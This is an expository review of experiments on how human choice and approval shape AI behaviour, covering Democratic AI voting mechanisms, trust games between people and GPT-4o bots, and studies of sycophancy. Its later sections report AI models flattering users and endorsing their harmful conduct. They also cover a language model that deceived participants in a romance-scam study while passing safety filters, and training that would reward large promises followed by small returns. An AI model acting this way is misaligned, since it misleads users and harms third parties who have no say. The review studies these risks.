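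A poor minority would have much less power. Suppose three players receive ten coins a round and the fourth receives four. If everyone contributes everything, the fund grows to 54.4 coins, and the liberal egalitarian rule pays each player 13.6. Now suppose a new rule pays the poor player nothing, so they stop contributing. The fund falls to 48 coins, but the other three get 16 each. Those three would probably vote for the new rule, although it leaves the poor player with only their own four coins.

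The same strategy fails against a single rich player. With endowments of ten, four, four and four, everyone gets 8.8 coins if they all contribute everything. If the three poorer players exclude the rich one, who then stops contributing, they get only 6.4 each. The voting experiments included only this kind of inequality, so they don't show how a vote-trained rule would treat a poor minority. Vote counts also don't measure how much the losers lose, so once someone is certain to vote against a rule, it can take more from them without losing any more votes.

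Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, raise a broader objection to Democratic AI, which they describe as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning. They argue that democracy involves more than finding the most popular policy, and also requires political leadership, organised groups and deliberation. In deliberation, people may change their minds after hearing each other's arguments, which cannot happen when a system only adds up their existing preferences.

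This is largely an objection to the name and to using the method as a substitute for politics. Koster and colleagues say they are not proposing government by AI, and that elected representatives should still decide which policies to implement. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom were on the same team, accept that training on votes is only a limited version of democracy. They hope language technology may eventually help people deliberate as well as vote.

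### How well the simulated voters predicted real votes

The simulated voters predicted the winning rule better than they predicted its margin. The preprint compares the AI-designed rule with three rivals under five sets of endowments. The simulated voters favoured the AI-designed rule in all 15 combinations, and real voters did so in 14. The exception was in the contest with the liberal egalitarian rule, where the predictions barely varied but the real votes varied considerably.

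| Endowments | Simulated votes for the AI-designed rule | Real votes for the AI-designed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

Some of this variation is probably chance, especially since the four people in a game tend to vote alike. Koster and colleagues combined the two most unequal conditions and found no reliable preference for either rule. Still, nothing in the simulation results suggested that the AI-designed rule might lose its advantage where inequality was greatest.

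The voting formula also had a gap, because it counted what the mechanism paid a player but not the coins they kept. In the earlier example, a head player who contributes all ten coins gets 8.8 back, while one who contributes nothing gets no payout but keeps ten. The formula scores the first outcome higher, although it leaves the player 1.2 coins worse off. A mechanism could therefore win simulated votes by drawing out contributions that left the contributor with fewer coins. The tests with real players provided a check on this, because those players could see their total earnings before voting.

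More generally, Tacchetti and colleagues point out that researchers need a good model of people to train a mechanism, but can't observe how people respond to that mechanism until they have built it. *HCMD-zero* (2022) addresses this by repeatedly collecting new human data. The researchers start with a random sharing rule and have people vote between two games played under it. They train simulated players on these votes, use them to improve the rule, and then test two copies of the new rule on more people. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, about seven cycles produced a rule more popular than strong human-designed alternatives.

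Fresh data keeps the simulated voters closer to real ones, but Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know their behaviour will train a mechanism may act strategically to influence it. Players in the original experiments had little reason to do this, since they were voting only on their own last four rounds.

### Rewarding earnings instead of votes

No independent team appears to have repeated the voting experiment, but several of the same researchers later trained a mechanism to increase people's earnings instead of their votes. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which a manager hands out resources from a common pool. Players keep some of what they receive and return the rest, which grows by 40%. If they return too little, the pool runs out. The AI manager's training reward was the total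 that the four players kept over 40 rounds.

In the first experiment, players under the AI manager earned about 150% more than those under the most productive of three simpler rules. The AI manager typically excluded players who returned nothing, then made them a generous offer a few rounds later. It also shared resources more equally when the pool was full. The researchers used these observations to write a simple rule that rewarded the biggest contributors but shared more equally when the pool was nearly full.

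A later experiment compared this simple rule with a retrained AI manager, with 80 groups of four playing under each. The AI manager produced higher total earnings, but players preferred the simple rule. They rated it fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. A mechanism trained on their approval might therefore have learned something different from one trained on their earnings.

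These ratings had no effect on what the participants played next. People may have liked the simple rule because it divided earnings more equally, or because it came with a better explanation. The researchers had told players how the simple rule worked, but described the AI manager only as trying to help everyone make as much money as possible. The original voting experiments avoided this problem by describing neither referee, so players had to judge both by what they paid out.

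## Language model bots competing with people to be trusted partners

An agent that writes messages can argue for itself before it has done anything, unlike the agents in Coins and the sharing rule in Democratic AI. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested how people choose between such agents and other people when money is at stake.

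The team's three experiments had 975 participants. Their conference paper, *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, also reports the first two and gives some details that the longer paper leaves out. The longer paper is a preprint and is not among the 2026 journal articles listed by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development or Université Toulouse Capitole, where the team works.

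### One round of the game

In each round, one player, the selector, receives ten points and writes a question to two candidates. Each candidate writes a reply that all three players can read. The selector then either keeps the ten points or gives them all to one candidate. If the selector gives them away, the game triples them to 30, and the chosen candidate decides how many to return.

Suppose the selector asks how many points each candidate will send back. Candidate A promises 15 but decides to return 11. Candidate B promises 19 and decides to return 19. These returns are close to the averages for people and bots in the first experiment.

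| Selector's decision | Selector gets | Candidate A gets | Candidate B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest in A | 11 | 19 | 0 |
| Invest in B | 19 | 0 | 11 |
| Keep the points | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The selector does much better with B, but must choose based only on the two replies. Both candidates set their return without knowing whether the selector has picked them. At the end of the round, the selector sees both returns, including what the rejected candidate would have sent back.

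Participants played in groups of 15, with five selectors and ten candidates, and met in new trios each round. Everyone was anonymous, so selectors couldn't build a relationship with a particular candidate. They could only learn how candidates in their group tended to behave, and perhaps what kinds of replies the ones who paid well wrote. Each participant received a bonus of up to £9, based on their points in three randomly selected rounds.

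In the mixed groups, five of the ten candidates were bots running on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The researchers gave each bot a name, a short invented personality and the rules of the game, but no advice on strategy. In every round, the program asked the bot first for a reply to the selector and then for its return, a whole number from 0 to 30. The program gave the bots no information about earlier rounds, so they could not learn from being chosen or rejected.

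### Generous bots without labels

Study 1 compared human-only groups with mixed groups, and the researchers didn't tell participants in either whether bots were present. In the human-only groups, candidates returned an average of 12.3 points, so selectors earned slightly more by investing their ten points than by keeping them. Selectors invested in 93% of rounds, and when they did, they picked the more profitable candidate about three times in four. Candidates made promises in 60% of their replies and often broke them, but selectors gradually learned to discount what candidates told them.

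In the mixed groups, bots returned an average of 19.1 points and people 11.4. The bots' returns also varied less, and bots that promised a particular figure generally kept to it. A computer, at least, could also easily tell the bots' replies from people's. The bots' replies averaged 120 characters, compared with 48 for people, even though the researchers had told the bots to write no more than one sentence.

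The bots returned nearly eight points more than their competitors but gained no advantage from it. Selectors chose people in 45% of rounds and bots in 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. Always picking the longer reply would have found the most profitable candidate in 76% of rounds, while the real selectors did so in 63%. Their failure to favor bots mostly affected the bots, since the selectors still earned more than those in human-only groups thanks to the high returns from the bots they happened to pick.

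At the end of the study, 83% of participants in mixed groups believed that their group contained at least one bot, but so did 55% of those in human-only groups. Such a general suspicion would not have helped selectors work out which replies came from the more generous candidates.

### Why people got the credit

Before seeing the results of each round, selectors guessed how much each candidate would return. In the mixed groups, they expected an average of 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from people, which was 5.4 points too low for bots and 1.4 too high for people.

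Selectors misjudged human candidates more as the game went on. According to Jiang and colleagues, selectors expected 11.8 points from human candidates in the first round, slightly less than the 12.9 those candidates returned. By the last round, selectors expected 13.7 points, but human candidates returned only 9.7. The most likely reason expectations rose is that selectors were crediting people with the bots' generosity.

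The conference paper also tested whether selectors simply disliked the bots' replies. Each extra point that a selector expected from one candidate over the other multiplied the odds of choosing that candidate by about 1.4. After the analysis controlled for these expectations, being a bot had no detectable effect on a candidate's chances. If the same relationship held for the true gap of 7.7 points, selectors who knew about the gap would have chosen a bot over a person about 92% of the time. This rough extrapolation suggests that the selectors were acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs.

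To examine how those beliefs formed, Jiang and colleagues adapted a standard model of learning from surprise, the Rescorla-Wagner model. After each round, the selector's belief changes by a fraction of the error in the last guess:

new belief = old belief + α × (actual return − old belief)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much one result changes the belief. The researchers allowed a surprise from a bot to also affect beliefs about people, and a surprise from a person to also affect beliefs about bots.

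For example, a selector might expect 13 points from everyone and have a learning rate of 0.2. A bot returns 19, six more than expected. If the selector can't tell bots from people, the expected return for both rises by 1.2 points, to 14.2. A person then returns 11, which is 3.2 less than expected, and both expectations fall to about 13.6. If this repeats often enough, the selector comes to expect roughly 15 points from everyone, halfway between what bots and people return.

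A selector who knows which candidate is a bot would instead expect 14.2 points from bots and 12.6 from people after the same two rounds. With more experience, these expectations would move towards 19 and 11. In the experiments, the version of the model with separate beliefs about bots and people predicted selectors' guesses better than the version with a single shared belief only when the candidates had labels. The model assumes that selectors learn only from the candidate they choose, although they could also see what the other one would have returned.

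### How labels changed the choice

In Study 2, the researchers told all participants that some candidates might be bots. In half the groups, an icon also showed whether each candidate was a bot or a person. The table gives selectors' choices at different points in the experiments. In the remaining rounds, the selectors kept their points.

| Study and condition | Rounds | Chose a bot | Chose a person |
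|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no labels | All nine analysed | 41% | 45% |
| 2, labels | First two | 36% | 53% |
| 2, labels | Last five | 54% | 39% |
| 3, no labels | Last nine | 50% | 41% |

At first, labels made selectors avoid the bots, even though in the first two rounds selectors expected more points from bots (13.7) than from people (12.1). They seem to have been willing to accept a slightly lower expected payoff to deal with a person.

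The reluctance didn't last. By the final round, selectors expected 13.4 points from people and 18.2 from bots, which was still 1.8 too low. They also learned to believe the bots' promises and to expect people to return less than promised. Selectors fell short of the most they could have earned by an average of 2.7 points with labels and 3.9 without.

The evidence for this reversal is modest in Study 2 alone. Only 15 groups had labels, and a difference as large as the one in the last five rounds would arise by chance about 4 or 5 times in 100 if selectors had no real preference. But Study 3 found the same pattern with new participants and 18 rounds instead of ten.

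Human candidates barely responded to the competition. They didn't return more or start writing like the bots, and in Study 2 they returned less in later rounds, which kept their earnings steady even though selectors chose them less often. Jiang and colleagues point out that human candidates faced a social dilemma. A person who returned more would improve the reputation of every human in the group but bear the whole cost, and selectors couldn't reward that person individually because candidates were anonymous.

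### What happened in longer games without labels

In Study 3, however, unlabelled bots also overtook people in the last nine rounds. Selectors may have slowly noticed differences in how candidates wrote. But the bots took the lead more because selectors chose people less often than because they chose bots more often. Compared with the first half, these selectors kept their points more often, whereas selectors in the labelled groups moved from people to bots.

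Selectors who had made larger errors in predicting the candidates' returns were more likely to keep their points instead of investing them. This is reasonable when some candidates are generous, others are not, and selectors can't tell them apart. But generous candidates lose out, because a selector who keeps the points rejects every candidate, including the bots.

The results therefore don't show that labels are the only way for generosity to help a candidate get chosen. More experience may have some of the same effect, though more slowly. In either case, generosity helped only to the extent that selectors could link good returns to something they could recognise before choosing.

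### When disclosure puts people off

Earlier research gave less reason to expect people to get over their reluctance. *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) studied a game in which two players repeatedly choose at the same time whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Scientific American reported that a bot posing as a person was better than people at getting its partners to cooperate. The researchers hoped that players who knew they were facing a bot would come to see its merits and overcome their distrust, but Talal Rahwan, one of the senior researchers, said they had "failed at this goal."

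The difference between the two games may explain why people learned in one and not in the other. In the repeated game, someone who distrusts the bot may betray it, and a bot that doesn't tolerate betrayal will then stop cooperating, so the player never sees how well it treats a cooperative partner. In Jiang and colleagues' game, the bots ignored earlier rounds, so selectors' suspicion could not make them less generous. Selectors also saw what a bot would have returned even when they had chosen its human competitor, which real partners seldom reveal, so they could learn that they had made a mistake without first taking the risk of choosing the bot.

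Other studies suggest that people treat known AI partners differently. Bazazi et al. (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, summarise earlier research as showing that people are often less willing to cooperate with AI than with other people and more likely to exploit it. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, describes a study in which AI made social decisions on people's behalf. Those people's partners became less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew AI was making the decisions, but behaved normally when they were unsure.

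Some of this reluctance may come from bots seeming cold. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* tested 400 US residents in a trust game with real payoffs. The researchers varied whether the partner was an AI agent or a person, and how warm and competent it was, and link lower trust in AI agents to low perceived warmth. If this is right, developers can reduce people's initial aversion to a labelled bot by making it seem warmer, though that may not indicate how it will behave, or by letting people see its record. In Study 2, a record of a few rounds was enough to reverse selectors' preference.

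Jiang and colleagues note that Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires some form of disclosure. Their findings suggest that disclosure may put a bot that treats people well at only a temporary disadvantage if people get clear feedback. They also suggest that a bot that treats people badly would have more to lose from a label, but this is a prediction because the experiments did not include such bots.

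### What selection would have taught the bots

These experiments did not train the bots, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's generosity probably came from the way developers train language models, including on human preferences. They gave the same instructions to five other language models, and all but one of the models they tested returned more than people did. This is mildly encouraging about such training. But the human candidates gave up money whenever they returned points, whereas GPT-4o had no use for the points it kept, so its generosity is weak evidence about how a model would act if sharing meant giving up something it could use.

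The structure of the game suggests what the bots would have learned if they had been trained on selection. If a bot earned one point of reward each time a selector picked it, and the algorithm treated every round separately, training would improve its message, as it would for any agent chosen on its message alone. The reward would not depend on how much the bot returned, so that amount could drift.

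The reply would probably come to include large promises. Selectors often asked candidates how many points they would return, and selectors in the human-only groups at first believed the answers. They became more sceptical after enough broken promises, but when a candidate was anonymous, the distrust it caused could fall on other candidates. A warm reply that promised a generous return, followed by a small one, would be a very simple form of performed warmth.

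Training could still encourage generosity if the reward covered a whole game. With labels, the five bots together won about one more selection per round in the second half of Study 2 than in the first two rounds, because selectors had learned what bots return. Bots trained on their combined selections over the game could in principle learn to return more. Training each bot only on its own selections would give it much less incentive to do so. If one bot cut its return from 19 points to 11, the average for all five would fall by only 1.6 points, and selectors would lower their expectations of all five equally.

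Bots from a single developer could avoid this problem, because the developer would benefit from their shared reputation. If several developers' bots carried the same label, each developer could gain by relying on the others' good conduct, much as human candidates did with the bots in Study 1.

Rewarding candidates for points kept, instead of selections won, would have different effects. Each figure in the table is a candidate's chance of selection multiplied by the average number of points it kept when chosen. The figures are approximate because they use average returns over the whole game.

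| Condition | Bot's expected points per round | Person's expected points per round |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, Study 1 | 0.41 × 10.9 = 4.5 | 0.45 × 18.6 = 8.4 |
| Labels, last five rounds of Study 2 | 0.54 × 10.8 = 5.8 | 0.39 × 17.8 = 6.9 |

Labels narrowed the earnings gap, but people still earned more than the bots even when selectors preferred the bots. A bot trained to collect points in the unlabelled game would have had a strong incentive to copy the human candidates and return less. Labels would have weakened that incentive, and might have removed it if selectors had eventually stopped choosing people.

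None of this has been tested with bots that learn. Jiang and colleagues raise the possibility that generous agents might develop distinctive ways of writing to set themselves apart from less trustworthy people. They leave open whether training would produce such signals or designers would have to add them. The signals would help selectors only as long as selfish agents didn't copy them, and a language model can easily copy a style of writing.

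### Trust won by conversation alone

A language model can also win more trust than people do when its partner has no returns to judge it by. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied the trust-building part of a romance scam, in which a fraudster uses a false identity to form a close relationship with someone and later take their money. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners. The researchers told participants that both partners were people, but one was a language model set up to text like a person.

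Participants scored the language model higher than the human operators on established scales of emotional trust (p = 0.007) and complied with its requests more often (46% versus 18%). The study had only 22 participants, so the size of these differences is uncertain, and the result depends partly on how good the human operators were at the task. But each participant dealt with both kinds of partner, so a generally trusting or suspicious person would have affected both scores.

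Unlabelled bots in Study 1 returned far more money than people did but gained no advantage, while the language model in the scam study gained a clear advantage through conversation. The settings differ in ways that could matter. Selectors in Study 1 read one short reply before each choice and soon saw the result in points, whereas participants in the scam study had a week of messages and no comparable result to check. Trust meant risking points in Study 1, while in the scam study it was measured mainly by questionnaire, though the compliance figures show that it extended to behaviour.

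Gressel and colleagues did not train their model on trust scores. Doing so would reward an agent for whatever kept the conversation convincing, and the scores would be the same whether its later requests were harmless or ruinous. Rewarding compliance would be worse, because it would train the agent to get people to do what it asks.

Checking the text of the conversations might not catch the problem either. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting dialogues through popular safety filters, which flagged none of them. They think this is mainly because friendly, supportive messages look harmless on their own, and the harm depends on what the sender later does with the trust.

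## Why people prefer assistants that agree with them

A selector in the trust game could check a bot's promise against the points it returned a moment later. Someone who asks a chat assistant for advice can judge whether the reply was clear and whether they felt understood, but they may not find out for weeks, if ever, whether the advice was good. Studies by several research groups generally find that people in this position reward agreement, though how much depends on who is judging and what the assistant agrees with.

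### Agreement in preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from human comparisons that Anthropic had collected for RLHF. GPT-4 labelled how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then used these labels to predict which reply the human rater had preferred, and was right 71.3% of the time.

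Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply raters preferred, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed a reply's chances by more than about six percentage points, so these raters only leaned towards agreement.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people would choose a persuasive falsehood over a correction. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and asked crowdworkers to compare two replies, one that explained the mistake and a convincing one that endorsed it. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. They didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up, so those who chose the false reply were probably persuaded by it rather than flattered.

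The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It scored the persuasive falsehood above a correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions, and above a correction with an explanation for 45% of the hardest ones. Optimising replies to score well on this model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore measured the preference for agreement separately for valid and invalid claims. They used three sets of human comparisons, including the one Sharma and colleagues had studied, and a language model scored how far each reply agreed with the user. On 299 test examples, the model's judgements of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority view of human labellers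 92% of the time.

| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred reply agreed more | Equal | Preferred reply agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for agreement with true claims. But on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the share of preferred replies that agreed more exceeded the share that agreed less by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and by only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, the share that agreed less was 2.3 points higher.

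Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to partner choice because its voters are real users comparing answers to their own messages. The large gap there suggests that people may be poor judges of agreement when the subject is their own conduct. But the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who is judging.

### How often assistants take the user's side

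*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, March 2026; preprint October 2025) reports the most detailed experiments on this preference, which focus on personal conflicts. The paper uses the term social sycophancy for excessive affirmation of a user's actions, perspective or self-image. An assistant can do this even while disagreeing with what the user says. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies that they did what was right for them, the reply contradicts the user but still flatters them.

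The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that clearly took a position. On everyday advice questions, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than human advisers did (the article's abstract gives 49%). The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

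Another 2,000 questions came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues selected posts where readers had voted against the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one post by someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human answer was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

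Reddit may be an unusually harsh standard. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that arguing is the norm there, although Cheng and colleagues report that their results hold with other baselines, including crowdworkers. Maier and colleagues compared AI and human advice more directly by having people talk with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant about how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. The AI affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, and human advisers did so in 47%. The difference therefore doesn't seem to come only from Reddit's norms, although the AI also wrote about eight times as many words, which gave it more chances to affirm people's plans.

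### What an agreeable reply changes

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In Studies 2a and 2b, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit posts in which the vote had gone against the poster, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In Study 3, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with an assistant that took one of these two positions. All participants then rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

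The table shows how much higher or lower average ratings on a seven-point scale were after affirming replies than after critical ones. The percentages give this difference relative to the average after critical replies.

| Study | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a: imagined conflict | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| 2b: imagined conflict | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
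| 3: own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters written after critical replies and 50% of those written after affirming ones.

People nevertheless preferred the affirming replies, rating them 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also reported 6 to 9% more trust in the assistant and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. These differences are smaller than the effects on participants' view of the conflict, but a developer who used any of these ratings as a reward would still be training the assistant to take the user's side.

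A friendly tone contributed little to this preference. Study 2a compared replies that sounded warm and human with replies that were neutral and machine-like. Tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt, how willing they were to repair the relationship, how they rated the reply's quality or whether they would return. These outcomes depended on whether the reply endorsed their behaviour. In advice, performed warmth may therefore consist largely of taking someone's side. An assistant can do that in a neutral tone, so removing compliments and exclamation marks would probably not solve the problem.

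Labelling the adviser as an AI didn't protect people either. In Study 2b, AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Participants who believed the advice came from an AI trusted it less and thought it was worse, but an affirming reply changed their view of the conflict just as much. Many participants described the affirming assistants as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in Study 2b the effects were stronger among people who saw the adviser as more objective.

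It is less certain that affirmation did harm in Study 3, which used real conflicts. The imagined conflicts came from people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong, but nobody knows who was at fault in the real ones, and some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. All three experiments also compared endorsement with disapproval, with no neutral reply, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the preference comes from liking agreement and how much from disliking criticism.

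### Liking agreement or disliking criticism

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes a study in which 500 people had short conversations about a personal matter with three unlabelled assistants. One affirmed their views, one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and one challenged them. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming assistant, compared with the third expected by chance.

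People who chose the agreeable assistant tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In a separate study of 391 people, participants felt that an affirming assistant gave them more emotional support and more recognition of their strengths than a neutral one, but not more useful information. Participants seem to have known they were getting support rather than better information, and many wanted that support.

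The preference may level off once an assistant is fairly agreeable. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and with no such instructions (the default). They first measured how accurate each version remained when a user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer. The objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

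In one experiment, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions of the assistant. In another, 198 people used one for feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the default. They did not rate the sycophantic versions detectably higher than the default. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people had used, so the lower ratings of the more critical, objective version did not reflect worse results.

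This conflicts less with the results of Ibrahim and colleagues than it may seem to. Their neutral assistant avoided agreeing at all, whereas the default version of GPT-5.4-mini already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one standard test. If approval rises with agreement only up to about that level, people would rate a neutral assistant lower than the default, but their ratings would give developers little reason to make the default more flattering. However, only about 50 people used each version in each of Naveed and Fain's experiments, so the experiments could easily have missed a small preference for extra flattery.

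Some evidence also comes from ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations flagged as potentially disempowering, roughly those that could undermine the user's own judgement, had a higher share of thumbs up than conversations in general. The analysis can't show that the flagged behaviour caused the approval, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

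### Choosing AI over a person

In the charity experiment, Maier and colleagues found that people strongly preferred advice from AI to advice from other participants. They rated the AI as more rational, more trustworthy and more convincing, each by about 0.9 to 1 standard deviations. They also noticed that it agreed with them more. But when people found an adviser more agreeable, whether human or AI, they also thought it was less manipulative, which could make flattery hard for them to detect.

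The human advisers were not experts, and they wrote an average of only 65 words per conversation, compared with the AI's 525. More than a third of the people they advised didn't believe they were talking to a person, although the main results were the same among those who did. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer ChatGPT to strangers who aren't experts and write little, which is an easier comparison for ChatGPT than a knowledgeable friend would be.

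People's existing preferences also affect their ratings. In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or another participant. The researchers then assigned them a partner at random, told them which kind it was, and had them talk for five minutes. The main analysis covered 944 people.

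Among participants who had wanted an AI, those who got one reported more empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction than those who got a person. The AI had no such general advantage among participants who had wanted a person. However, when a language model was used to code the conversations, the AI scored as equally empathetic towards both groups. Users therefore rated similar replies differently depending on which partner they had wanted. A reward based on these ratings would partly measure whether users had wanted an AI in the first place.

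People's choice of future partner also depended on whom they had just talked to. Of the participants who had talked with an AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that contact with AI makes people more willing to choose it again. But judging by the group sizes, about 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had preferred AI to begin with, so most of the difference came from people who came to prefer a human partner after talking to one.

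### When the chooser can't see the harm

An assistant trained on people's choices could harm them and still keep their approval if they don't notice the harm. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people notice bad advice. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 tricky questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The model argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it. Depending on the student's group, it was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer.

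This feedback helped students judge the model's advice. In the final conversation, the model argued against each student's original answer to a question the student was unsure about. It persuaded 95% of students who had received good advice from it and 61% of those it had misled four times in a row. Students also rated the model that had always been wrong as less likeable and less reliable, so in this setting their ratings contained information about the quality of the advice.

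Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people learned to tell a helpful model from an unhelpful one only when they received feedback. With feedback, they adopted the helpful model's answer 67% of the time and the unhelpful model's answer 21% of the time. Without it, they adopted the helpful model's answer 38% of the time and the unhelpful model's 48%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

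The researchers chose difficult questions and told the model to mislead people, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary assistants deceive their users. But the figures support the argument that people can learn whom to trust, provided they find out soon enough who was right, as the selectors in the trust game did.

A developer could apply the same principle by asking for a rating after the user has seen the result. A programmer can say the next day whether the code worked. A delayed rating would help much less with advice about a quarrel, because the person who followed it may never know whether an apology would have saved the friendship. Jones and colleagues point out that clear, prompt feedback is often missing in interpersonal and political matters, and that feedback on financial or career advice arrives late.

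### When the harm falls on someone without a vote

Better feedback doesn't help if the person harmed isn't the one choosing the assistant. Suppose a man borrows his sister's car without asking and returns it with an empty tank. One assistant tells him that she is overreacting, and another suggests that he apologise and pay for the petrol. Only he rates the replies, so his sister's view of them isn't counted.

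Even if he foresaw every consequence, he could still choose the worse reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first reply is worth 3 to him and −4 to his sister, while the second is worth 2 to each of them. The second is better overall, with a total of 4 compared with −1. But if he cares only about himself, he will choose the first, and a reward based on his choice will be higher for that reply.

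If he gives his sister's interests a weight w relative to his own, the first reply is worth 3 − 4w to him and the second 2 + 2w. He will prefer the second whenever w is greater than one sixth, so even modest concern for her would be enough, provided he thinks of her when he chooses. Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person's point of view. An agreeable assistant can thus weaken the other person's main protection.

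The players in Democratic AI were better protected than the sister, because everyone the rule affected had a vote and could stop contributing. She can refuse to lend her car again, but the assistant loses nothing if she does. Training the assistant on more votes from users wouldn't fix this, because people in her position still wouldn't have a vote.

It is uncertain how much current assistants harm third parties. Cheng and colleagues measured participants' intentions and letters but did not follow up with the other people in the conflicts. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a related effect in a further study with 1,099 participants. A single conversation with an affirming assistant did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral assistant did. The two results are compatible if much of the effect in the earlier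 experiments came from criticism prompting people to apologise.

In the charity experiment, Maier and colleagues entered participants in a lottery for the £97 and promised to divide the winner's prize as that person had decided. People who consulted the AI gave an average of £25.80, those who consulted another person gave £28.30, and those who had no advice gave £30.40. These differences could easily be due to chance. But the results are compatible with anything from a £10 reduction in giving after AI advice to a £1 increase, so they don't rule out a meaningful loss to the charity.

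The AI's suggestions also changed to suit its audience. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested giving an average of £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 suggested by human advisers. Maier and colleagues think it was accommodating the users' own views. That may be reasonable when people are deciding what to do with their own money, but the charity, which stood to receive less, had no part in the conversation.

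### Being heard as a benefit

People who choose an agreeable assistant may still benefit from it. Shi and colleagues found that people who preferred to share their feelings with an AI expected it to be much less judgmental than a person. A frightened or ashamed user may need to describe the problem before they can think about solving it, in which case a kind response is part of the help.

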